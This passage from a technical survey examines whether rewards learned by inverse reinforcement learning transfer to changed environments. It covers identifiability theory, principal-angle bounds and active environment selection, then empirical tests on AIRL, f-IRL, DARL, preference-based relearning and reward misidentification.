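In environment C, an agent in state 0 can stay there or move to state 1, but it cannot leave state 1. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in state 0 with a probability of about 96% at each step. If it starts in state 0, its true return is 5.9, including the bonus, compared with a best possible return of 15.5. If it starts in state 1, it loses nothing because it cannot leave. The average loss over the two starting states is 4.81, compared with a best possible average return of about 16.2.

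(The formula for C as printed in the paper places the choice in state 1 instead of state 0, and that gives a loss of only 1.14. The published loss of 4.81 follows from the version described here, as does the distance of 1.51 that the paper reports between the two rewards, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

Environment A also shows that the state-only theorem of Fu and colleagues can fail when outcomes are random. Each state can lead to both states, so the decomposability condition holds. The true reward and its negative are both state-only and both fit, yet the negative fails in C. The example also meets the rank condition of Zhang and colleagues. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the AIRL guarantee with deterministic dynamics as an explicit assumption. For random dynamics it adds a "completeness condition", which is in effect Cao and colleagues'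 requirement. The note also identifies a separate difficulty for AIRL when outcomes are random: the value of an action depends on an average over next states, but AIRL's shaping term uses only the one next state that occurred.

### The angle between two environments

A yes-or-no condition can't distinguish a δ of 0.001 from a δ of 0.7, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with the angle between the sets of rewards that fit each environment. A reward can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The rewards that fit environment A exactly form a flat sheet through the true reward, and those that fit it approximately form a slab around that sheet. The rewards that approximately fit demonstrations from both A and B lie where their two slabs overlap. If the sheets cross at a steep angle, the overlap is small and every reward in it is close to the true one.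 If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin, and rewards at its far ends may be very different from the true one.

In Example 3.3, each sheet is a line if we ignore constants. With δ = 0.1, the two lines meet at an angle of 3.8 degrees. The reversed reward is 2 units from the true one, but it lies on A's line and only 0.13 units from B's.

*Principal angles* extend this idea to sheets of any dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one sheet and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero because both sheets contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

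Suppose the demonstrators in two source environments each lose at most ε̂ when the learned reward scores them. Theorem 3.10 then guarantees that the reward is ε-transferable to *every* possible dynamics on the same states and actions, with

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

The constants η and σ describe how closely behaviour and reward are related. They depend on the discount factor, the size of the environment and the strength of the bonus for randomness. When δ is 0.1, the sine term alone multiplies the source error by about 900. When δ is 0.75, the largest value the example allows, the angle is 36 degrees and the multiplier is about 11.

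The other constants are much worse. For the usual entropy bonus, they contain a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, two of the factors alone, 2¹² and e²⁰, multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constant tends to be large, but note that it covers the worst case. They don't know whether it could be much smaller. Using the Tsallis entropy as the bonus instead avoids the exponential growth. With either bonus, the bound gets worse as the demonstrator becomes more consistent, because a demonstrator that almost never takes the inferior action gives little information about how inferior it is. So the theorem establishes what transfer depends on, but the size of its bound would rarely help someone decide whether to deploy a learned reward.

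With a single source environment, the guarantee covers only similar targets. Theorem 3.11 bounds the loss in a target P by

ε = (2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max)

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target, and D here is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner would consider. More demonstrations shrink the first term in the brackets and leave the second as it is. Since a small change in the probabilities can produce only a small angle, the theorem confirms, for rewards on states and actions, that slight changes do limited harm as long as the candidate rewards are bounded.

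But two environments can look very different and still have an angle of zero. When δ = 0, environment A sends the agent to state 0 three times in four and B sends it there one time in four, whatever it does. The trajectories would look very different, but the second environment adds no information about the reward because the agent can't influence them in either one. Experimenters should therefore vary what the demonstrator's actions achieve, not just how the environment looks or where the agent tends to end up.

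Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the prediction in a small grid world with wind. One demonstrator had a north wind and the other an east wind of equal strength. The wind pushed the agent an extra cell with a probability between 0.01 and 1, and a stronger wind gave a larger second angle. They learned a reward from between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per environment, then used it under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions' effects were swapped. In both targets the loss fell as the angle grew, as the theorem predicts. These results depend on the demonstrator randomising in the assumed way. If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, a reward that fits its behaviour well need not be similar to the true one, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect comparable guarantees to be difficult to obtain without restricting the rewards.

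### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, a learner with a limited number of demonstrations should choose carefully where to request them. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner maintains a probability for each candidate reward. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret over the candidates. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this minimum is highest.

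Two mazes illustrate the rule for a learner with two candidate rewards, which have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In the first maze, a single six-step route satisfies both candidates, so the compromise has no regret and a demonstration would not show which candidate is right. In the second, the more probable candidate's goal is six steps away, and the less probable one's is twelve steps away on a different route. The best compromise goes to the nearer goal and has an expected regret of 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.085 (the authors' slides give 0.06). The learner requests a demonstration in the second maze because the demonstrator's route will show which candidate is right.

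For larger problems, the authors combined the rule with AIRL and tested the resulting rewards in new versions of four simulated tasks. One is a maze, and the other three involve a hopping, a running and a swimming body. The table gives the test scores (higher is better).

| Task | AIRL, chosen environments | AIRL, random environments | AIRL, one environment | Copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
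| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments deliberately worked better than picking them at random in the maze and swimming tasks. In the hopping and running tasks, random choice did slightly better, but the difference was within the reported uncertainty. In those two tasks, the benefit of using several environments is clearer than the benefit of choosing them. In the swimming task, a policy copied directly from the demonstrations scored almost twice as high as the best learned reward, so that task is poor evidence that anything about the reward had to transfer.

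The rule has no guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs. Villin and colleagues give one for a different rule, under stronger assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator's degree of randomness must also be known. (If the assumed degree is wrong, the guarantee gains an error term proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is under the assumed model.) In each round, the learner requests demonstrations in one environment from a fixed list.

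For each environment, the learner calculates how strongly optimal behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights in every possible direction. Demonstrations give no information about directions that don't affect behaviour. The learner adds up the information gathered so far in each direction, then selects the environment where behaviour depends most on the directions with the least information. These calculations need a rough initial estimate of the reward, so the method starts with a warm-up that goes through all the environments in turn.

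After the warm-up, the worst loss across the list shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves the bound, whereas halving the source error in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis takes four times as many. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, but the corresponding bound for a learner that keeps cycling through the list grows with the number of environments. For targets outside the list, Villin and colleagues add a term for directions of the reward that no environment on the list reveals. A better list can reduce this term, but more demonstrations can't.

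Villin and colleagues tested the method on a list of 100 random mazes, each with 49 positions and three goals of unknown worth. Active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the list reached with 100. This fivefold reduction came from a variant with no warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. The version with the guarantee caught up after about 60 demonstrations. They infer that the warm-up is longer than necessary. They can't compute the length the theorem requires, so they used a third of the demonstrations for it.

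The active learner often selected mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An entropy-regularised demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the positions it can reach are worth the same. A demonstrator who walks straight to a goal never provides this useful information. A human asked to perform an impossible task might react differently, for instance by giving up.

A second experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions, and recorded the worst loss over 1,000 dynamics that the learner had never seen. When the ten source environments differed from one another to very uneven degrees, the worst loss was 0.126 with active selection, 0.165 with the environment-design rule and 0.196 with cycling through the list. A reward learned from only one environment lost 0.244, more than the 0.200 of a policy copied from one environment. The copied policy also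 did better when the sources were about equally diverse, losing 0.151 against 0.182 for the reward. The rewards had a free value for each state and action, so one environment left one number per state undetermined. Under those conditions, copying the policy worked better than inferring a reward, contrary to the usual argument for IRL.

### Fixing one reward by convention

Often there is only one source environment, and the learner has to choose among the rewards that fit. Economists have long done this by *normalisation*, which means fixing some rewards in advance. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version, in which the analyst picks an anchor policy and specifies its average one-step reward in each state. This supplies the one number per state that the demonstrations don't determine.

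The two-room example without the heavy door shows why this choice matters. Suppose the analyst takes L in s0 and staying put in either room as the anchor, and declares all three rewards to be 0. The demonstrator's preference for R then has to come from a reward of 9 on R itself. This reward fits the source perfectly, but after the swap it sends the agent to the wrong room. If the analyst instead declares that staying in y is worth 1, the same data yield the true reward and the agent goes to y, but the analyst can't tell from the demonstrations which declaration is correct.

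Hao and colleagues prove bounds on regret in a target environment, but they measure that regret against the anchored reward. If the anchor is wrong about the demonstrator, the bounds still hold, but the agent can pursue the wrong objective. Hao and colleagues write that the paper is "not about resolving all reward ambiguities". They study how errors in the source estimate spread to the target. The obvious method estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any misfit left over from the first stage carries into the second. Their alternative solves both stages together, which removes the main effect of that misfit.

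They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations, with no treatment as the anchor. For the target environment, they changed how patients respond. With 2,500 source episodes, the joint method cut the error in the estimated values of the target states from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method also reached a regret of 0.168, although the error in its learned reward was almost four times as large (18.6 against 4.8). In this test, behaviour in the target showed almost nothing about the reward's accuracy. The joint methods also let target data influence the estimate, so this is not a strict transfer test, in which the reward is frozen beforehand.

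Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, take a bounded set of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, without claiming to know which is correct, and aim for the average of the policies that these rewards would produce in the new setting. They prove that an agent can obtain this policy by planning with a single reward, the centroid of the set, for which they give a formula. This is a reasonable hedge when there is no other information about the reward. But the centroid depends on where one draws the boundary of the set, and there is no reason to expect the demonstrator's own reward to lie at the centre.

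### Misjudged discount factors

Nearly all these guarantees assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's discount factor. For example, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 can take 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. The later prize is worth only 0.75 now, so the demonstrator takes the 1 point. A learner that believes the factor is 0.9 will infer that the later prize is worth at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23 points, and might settle on 0.8. In a new environment where both prizes are equally close, an agent with that reward takes the 1-point prize over the 3-point one, even though the reward fits every demonstration from the source environment.

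Cao and colleagues proved that several demonstrators with different discount factors can narrow down a shared reward, but the learner has to know the factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* studies the case where the learner has to infer them along with the reward. More rewards then fit, because a reward only has to match the demonstrations for some choice of discount factors, which may not be the true ones.

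## Simulated tests in changed environments

The guarantees described so far mostly assume a known list of states and abundant data. A simulated robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, the learner does not know its dynamics, and a neural network or fitted formula replaces the table of rewards. Few of the theorems cover this case, so researchers test it directly. Fu and colleagues ran three experiments on AIRL that became a model for later papers, which reuse their maze, their simulated ant and sometimes their scores.

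### How AIRL trains a reward

AIRL's classifier and learner train against each other in rounds. In each round, the classifier estimates the probability D that a single step came from the demonstrator and not from the learner, whose current policy is π. Fu and colleagues give this estimate a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Training the classifier means adjusting the scoring function f. The learner then updates its policy to maximise

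log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s)

On average, −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. The learner therefore maximises f plus the usual entropy bonus. Over successive rounds, its behaviour should become indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, and D should then be one half at every step.

A classifier that outputs one half everywhere gives no guidance as a reward, so generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method with an ordinary classifier, produces a policy but no useful reward. AIRL avoids this problem by keeping part of f. In the version designed for transfer, that part is the state-only reward g.

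Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with a policy copied from GAIL and with GAN-GCL, a method that applies the same kind of classifier to whole trajectories instead of single steps. They ran AIRL and GAN-GCL with two kinds of reward, one that depended only on the state and one that depended on both the state and the action. In the robot experiments, they trained all the agents with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

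### Random problems, a maze and an ant

The smallest experiment used decision problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The agent started in state 1 and earned 1 point for any action in state 0. AIRL's state-only reward matched the true reward up to a constant, while its state-action reward contained shaping.

Random dynamics make this an easy case. Under Cao and colleagues' condition, a state-only reward is ambiguous only if some non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. With four actions, this gives three equations in each of the 16 states, so the function's 16 values must satisfy 48 equations. When the transition probabilities are drawn at random, almost certainly only constant functions satisfy them all. An environment where actions have similar effects would be a harder test.

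In the maze test, the way around the wall moves from the left to the right. An agent trained in the changed maze on AIRL's state-only reward scored −8.82, almost the same as the −8.45 of an agent trained on the true reward. The copied policy scored −29.9. An agent trained on AIRL's state-action reward scored slightly worse, at −31.2, because that reward favored the old path, which the wall now blocked. In this test, inferring a reward was better than copying the policy only when the reward depended on the state alone.

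In the third experiment, the ant learned to run forwards and then had to run with two legs disabled. The healthy ant ran sideways, but the disabled ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. With every other learned reward, and with the copied policy, the ant did not move forwards. The disabled ant's new gait is good evidence that the state-only reward rewarded more than resemblance to the demonstrator's movements.

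The ant's scores are less impressive than its new gait. The state-only reward led to a score of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward and −58.8 for the copied policy. This result, the best-known success in this literature, is about 41% of the true-reward score and closes about half the gap between the copied policy and the true reward. In the maze, the learned reward closed 98% of the corresponding gap. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze much better than the ant.

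If the learned reward had equalled the true one plus a constant, training on it should have given roughly the same score. The shortfall suggests that the learned reward differed from the true one in some way that affected behaviour or made training harder, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that exact recovery is difficult in environments of this size. Another possible reason is that the true reward depended on actions as well as states, which the theorem behind AIRL assumes it does not. Ants that made no progress scored well below zero, so either they slid backwards or the reward included a penalty, perhaps for effort, which would depend on the action.

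Fu and colleagues also compared the methods without transfer. On the ordinary ant, AIRL's policy scored 1,239 with a state-action reward and 1,089 with a state-only reward. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running body, the scores were 1,840 and 892, and the demonstrator scored 1,811. Choosing between the two kinds of reward by their performance in the source environment would have favored the state-action reward, which failed in the target environment.

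### The disabled ant again

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (*f-IRL*, 2020) repeated the ant experiment with another way of learning the reward. Their method compares how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state. If the learner visits some states less often than the demonstrator, f-IRL raises the reward for trajectories that pass through them, trains the policy further and compares again. The reward depends only on the state, so the method needs no separate shaping term.

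Ni and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds a bonus for randomness. On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1, and maximum entropy IRL, a 2008 method that searches for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable, scored 145.5. They also ran AIRL but could not match its published score of 130.3, so they reported that score instead of their own.

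The SAC rows in the table come from Ni and colleagues, and the other rows come from Fu and colleagues. Higher scores are better.

| What the target agent used | Learning algorithm in the target | Maze | Disabled ant | Share of the true-reward score on the ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | TRPO | −8.45 | 315.5 | 100% |
| AIRL, state-only | TRPO | −8.82 | 130.3 | 41% |
| AIRL, states and actions | TRPO | −31.2 | −41.4 | below zero |
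| GAN-GCL, state-only | TRPO | −41.8 | −43.4 | below zero |
| GAN-GCL, states and actions | TRPO | −40.2 | −44.8 | below zero |
| Policy copied from GAIL | none | −29.9 | −58.8 | below zero |
| Maximum entropy IRL, state-only | SAC | not tested | 145.5 | 46% |
| f-IRL, state-only | SAC | not tested | 141.1 | 45% |
| f-IRL, best run, up to 50 demonstrations | SAC | not tested | 232.5 | 74% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Fu and colleagues don't state how many demonstrations they used for the ant, and Ni and colleagues say 16 in one place and 32 in another. The score of 232.5 is from the best single run, whereas Fu and colleagues averaged their scores over five runs. The percentages also depend on a ceiling of 315.5, which came from TRPO. If a SAC agent trained on the true reward scored higher, the last three percentages would fall.

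Ni and colleagues also give the copied policy's score on the ant as −29.9, which is the maze score from the original table. The correct score is −58.8, so the error makes the copied policy look better than it was, but it doesn't affect the ranking of the methods.

AIRL, maximum entropy IRL and f-IRL fit their rewards in different ways, but all three scored between 130 and 146 with a state-only reward. Restricting the reward to states therefore probably contributes more to transfer than AIRL's adversarial training does. The restriction isn't enough on its own, since GAN-GCL failed with a state-only reward. Fu and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of classifying whole trajectories, which made GAN-GCL perform poorly even in the source environment.

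Ni and colleagues' trouble with AIRL may also have started before any transfer. Even with extensive tuning and no change of environment, their SAC version of AIRL reached 19% of the demonstrator's return on the half-cheetah and close to none on three other bodies. A reward from a method that failed to learn the source task is unlikely to work in a different one.

### Rewards that mislead beginners

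An agent in the target environment usually starts untrained, so the learned reward has to guide unskilled behaviour. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that adversarial methods are poorly suited to this. These methods train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator from the current learner. By the end of training, the learner is skilled, and the classifier may no longer recognise unskilled behaviour.

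They checked this on the half-cheetah by saving GAIL's classifier every five rounds and using each saved version to score data from policies at many levels of skill. The early classifiers were better at recognising poor behaviour. The late ones gave poor policies higher rewards than good ones, so an untrained policy that learned from them would learn the wrong behaviour. Fu and colleagues had noticed the same tendency and trained their classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds to reduce it.

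A transfer test can fail because the learned reward contains shaping that suits only the old dynamics, or because the reward steers untrained agents toward the wrong behavior in any environment. An experimenter can tell these apart by also training a new agent on the frozen reward in the source environment.

Luo and colleagues designed DARL to deal with both problems. To handle beginners, it saves a classifier every five rounds, about 100 in a run of 500 rounds, and averages their rewards. To handle the dynamics, it encodes the state and the action with separate neural networks, trained so that the combined code gives as little information as possible about the next state. If the classifier can't predict the next state, it can't build shaping from it. Unlike a state-only reward, DARL's reward can still depend on actions.

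Removing information about the next state from the code is difficult because the current state is a good predictor of the next one. A body that is running now will almost certainly be running a moment later, so a code with no information about the next state would also lose most of the information about the current one. A weight sets the balance between removing the former and keeping the latter. On the half-cheetah, a weight of zero allowed learning in the original environment but none in the changed one, while too large a weight also hurt performance. Luo and colleagues could judge each weight by the true reward, but someone who needs IRL because the reward is unknown cannot.

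The tests of DARL changed gravity instead of disabling legs, so their results don't belong in the table above. For each of four simulated bodies, the researchers drew 20 values of gravity between 5.3 and 18.0 m/s² (Earth's is about 9.8) and picked one at random before each trajectory. Agents trained on DARL's reward performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and learned faster. Training a policy on the other learned rewards failed.

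The faster learning shows that a transfer score depends on how easy a reward is to learn from, as well as on the behaviour it favours. The result is also weak evidence about whether a reward was needed. Luo and colleagues report that DARL's agents did no worse than a policy copied from the source, and much of an old gait may still work when gravity changes.

They also measured *reward consistency* by training an agent on each learned reward and comparing each version of its policy with the next. Consistency is the share of these comparisons in which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction.

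| Body | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, states and actions | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

A random guess would be right about half the time, so the AIRL rewards gave little guidance. This looks very different from AIRL's result in the maze. One possible explanation is that Luo and colleagues took each rival's reward from its final classifier. If they included AIRL's shaping term, which Fu and colleagues discard before transfer, the test was unfair to AIRL.

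Another weakness of the measure is that each reward is tested on policies trained with that reward, so some rewards are tested on easier comparisons than others. Policies are easy to rank when training steadily improves them, but if improvement soon stops, many are nearly equal and noise may determine the result. Ranking one shared set of policies under every reward would remove this difference.

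### The choice of learning algorithm

A transfer test uses reinforcement learning twice, first within the IRL method to recover the reward and then to train an agent in the target environment. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the two stages need different algorithms. They recommend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from recent experience, for the first stage and SAC for the second.

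Their theoretical argument concerns SAC's bonus for randomness. They prove that a state-only reward recovered with SAC has the form

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)]

Here r is the true reward, Φ is a shaping function, α is the size of the bonus and π is the demonstrator's policy. The last term depends on how the demonstrator behaved under the source dynamics, so it might mislead an agent in the target environment.

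But the theorem assumes that the demonstrator maximises the reward alone, while the learner maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus. The guarantee of Fu and colleagues assumes an entropy-regularised demonstrator, whose policy already reflects the bonus. If the demonstrator and learner have the same bonus, the extra terms cancel. The last term is also zero if the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The theorem therefore shows the risk of using the wrong model of the demonstrator, but not that SAC is unsuitable in general.

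Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for the same advice in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Training on old experience, which comes from policies the learner has since abandoned, can make reward recovery less stable. In the target environment, the reward is fixed, so reusing old experience mainly saves time. This argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the demonstrator treats randomness.

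The earlier paper's experiments included the ant and three pairs of mazes. One pair reversed the side of the opening, as in the original test, and the other two used a more complicated maze as the target. Both papers report that combining PPO and SAC improves transfer. But Luo and colleagues used PPO throughout and still found that AIRL's rewards gave poor guidance, so using PPO in the source environment is evidently not enough to make AIRL work.

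If the same frozen reward gives different scores with different algorithms, the score depends on both the reward and the algorithm. A low score with an inefficient algorithm may therefore be weak evidence about the reward. The best remedy is to train another agent on the true reward, with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience, and compare the scores. Fu and colleagues did this with TRPO, but Ni and colleagues trained their agents with SAC and took the true-reward score they used as a ceiling from the earlier TRPO experiment.

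### Rewards that cover only the demonstrated states

The experiments in *BC-IRL* kept the dynamics the same and changed the starting positions and goals. New starting positions are harmless in theory, but a learned reward can fail if the demonstrations cover only part of the environment.

Suppose the goal is at the centre of a square room and every demonstration starts due west of it. A reward that depends only on east–west position, and is highest at the centre, would lead an agent from the west to the goal. But an agent that starts due north of the goal already has the best east–west position, so it has no reason to move. During training, the learner may wander a little to the north or south, which lets the IRL method correct the reward near the demonstrated path, but neither the learner nor the demonstrator ever has to visit the northern edge.

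The *BC-IRL* study found failures of this kind in existing methods, whose rewards overfitted to the demonstrations. In one of its examples, a point mass has to reach a goal at the centre of a two-dimensional space. According to Zhang and colleagues, maximum entropy methods aim for high rewards around the demonstrations, while BC-IRL adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better. In the hardest tests with robot arms and hands, BC-IRL's rewards led to more than twice the success rate of the other methods.

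Gui and Doshi (2025) try to learn a more general reward from more varied demonstrations. They learn an abstract reward from two or more versions of a task, then use it to train an agent in a new version. Their approach resembles the theoretical results on several source environments, but it must also find a description of the states that suits all the versions.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists some scores that probably come from this work. Its page *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)* lists 2,918 for a method called TraIRL, 1,598 for f-IRL and 3,369 for the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 0,2 disabled (Target)*, where a different pair of legs is disabled, lists 3,157, 1,653 and 3,591 in the same order. TraIRL therefore reached 87% and 88% of the expert's score, and f-IRL reached 47% and 46%.

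These raw scores are about ten times those on the original disabled ant, so the two experiments must differ in their scoring, episode length or the ant itself. The percentages are easier to compare, and f-IRL's are close to the 45% that Ni and colleagues found. The comparison is tentative because the pages don't describe the experiments. A method that learns from several versions also has information that a method that learns from only one lacks, and the pages don't show whether f-IRL had the same demonstrations.

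A more recent listing, Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* (May 2026), gives normalised transfer scores of 96 for TRIRL, 29 for NEAR and 6 for AIRL. In the original maze, AIRL's reward was almost as good as the true one. The low score could come from a harder maze or a poor implementation of AIRL, but it suggests that the original result does not reliably predict how AIRL will do in someone else's maze.

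### Choices that favour a pass

The true rewards in these tests are simple. They favour occupying one state out of 16, reaching a fixed goal or running forwards. The experimenters also know them in advance, so they can easily choose a suitable form for the learned reward, even without intending to. The state-only restriction suits all three tasks, apart from any penalty for effort, but it would not suit a demonstrator who avoids a door because it is heavy.

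In the robot experiments, Fu and colleagues also used a linear function for AIRL's reward term but a two-layer neural network for GAN-GCL's. If forward speed is one of the inputs, a linear function can represent a reward for running forwards almost perfectly, but little else. A linear function of position can also draw an agent towards a goal at the edge of a maze, but it can't have a peak in the middle. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefits of AIRL's training from those of a simpler reward. Using the same type of reward function for both methods would have separated them.

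The tests also use few target environments. Fu and colleagues tested each robot reward in one altered environment, averaging over five runs. Repeated runs show how much the result depends on chance in training, but not whether the reward would transfer to other mazes or other injuries. The DARL experiments cover more conditions by testing 20 values of gravity, though these vary only one physical quantity.

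The experimenters also choose the changes. Moving the wall and disabling some of the ant's legs were useful tests because the copied policy failed badly in both cases, so success required more than repeating the old behaviour. But the same reward still fits the task after either change. Being near the goal is still good when the wall moves, and forward speed is still good when the ant has fewer working legs.

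Harder tests would include changes that might expose a wrong reward. An experimenter could add states that were unreachable in the source environment, change the penalty for particular actions, or separate two features that always occurred together in the demonstrations. In the maze, for instance, moving the goal would expose a reward tied to its old location, as moving the charger would for the delivery robot.

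## Giving the learned reward to a different agent

The mildest transfer test is relearning, which changes only the agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used it on rewards inferred from comparisons instead of demonstrations. An agent called the *sampler* supplies clips of its behaviour, a labeller picks the better of two clips, and a neural network learns to give the preferred clips a higher total reward. After each round of comparisons, the sampler trains on the updated reward. The reward is then frozen, and a new agent, the *relearner*, trains on it.

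The usual model of the labeller is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. The labeller chooses at random between clips with equal totals, and picks the better one about 95% of the time if its total is 3 points higher. McKinney and colleagues used a program that applied this formula to the true reward instead of human labellers.

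### Better samplers, worse rewards

Their main experiment used the half-cheetah, whose true reward is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. The network received all the inputs it needed to represent this reward. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, for a total of 50.

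More training made the samplers better but the relearners worse, so anyone who judged the rewards by the samplers' performance would have preferred the ones that were worst for training a new agent.

The clips may explain this. A sampler that trains for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running. With 1 million steps, the clips cover good and bad running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the network overfits to good running and learns little about the transition from bad to good, which matters to an agent that is just starting to train. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that late classifiers were inaccurate on poor policies with the same body.

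The reversal did not occur in every environment. In a small grid where the agent had to reach one corner, the relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and training the samplers for longer did not hurt the relearners.

### False rewards in unvisited states

Relearning can also fail in another way on a larger grid of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers usually stay inside, so the clips contain little information about the outside. The network's rewards there are therefore close to arbitrary, and some are higher than any reward inside.

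The sampler is partly protected from these false rewards because a falsely attractive cell it visits can appear in the next batch of clips, where the labeller's choices will correct the reward. These corrections stop once the reward is frozen. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their rewards. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed.

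A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the best visited cell has a reward of 2, and a network's estimates for 200 unvisited cells scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 2 is 99%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to below 0.1%. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some errors, so averaging helps them less than this. McKinney and colleagues also caution that a remedy that works in small experiments may not work in larger ones.

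### From comparisons to demonstrations

The exact results don't apply to IRL, which uses different data, but the underlying problem probably does. A labeller can at least compare two bad clips, whereas a competent demonstrator provides no bad behaviour at all. Adversarial methods depend on their own learner for examples of bad behaviour, and DARL addresses this weakness. Its average over saved classifiers resembles the five-network average, except that its classifiers were also trained against learners at different levels of skill.

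However, Ni and colleagues found that new agents trained on f-IRL's rewards matched the demonstrator, according to McKinney and colleagues. Relearning therefore doesn't fail for all learned rewards, and the risk of failure depends on the method.

Researchers had run relearning tests before, but usually as a minor part of a paper. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program that knew the game's score labelled the comparisons. The agent and the reward model trained together, and the agents beat pure imitation in seven games. They also froze the learned rewards and trained new agents on them, which the paper covers in about half a page. McKinney and colleagues cite this test as evidence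 that relearning can fail in more complex tasks, though they say the cause may not be the same.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Another way to test a learned reward is to check whether it predicts comparisons that were not in its training data. This takes much less compute than training a new agent, but a reward can pass the test and still produce bad behaviour in an agent trained on it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this *reward misidentification* in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

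The researchers studied three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories using the true reward. The researchers fitted a reward to these labels, tested it on 1,770 new pairs and then trained agents on it for a million steps. They trained other agents on the true reward for comparison. The last two columns of the table give the scores of both groups of agents under the *learned* reward.

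| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success, agent trained on true reward | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Learned-reward score, agent trained on true reward | Learned-reward score, agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 83% | 10% | 3.4 | 45.0 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% | 124.0 | 277.2 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% | 10.3 | 16.6 |

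In each task, the worse agent scores higher than the better one under the learned reward. This rules out poor training as the explanation, because training produced behaviour that scores higher under the learned reward than success does. Other transfer tests could use the same check whenever the true reward is known. If an agent fails but a successful agent still scores higher under the learned reward, the failure is at least partly due to the learning algorithm.

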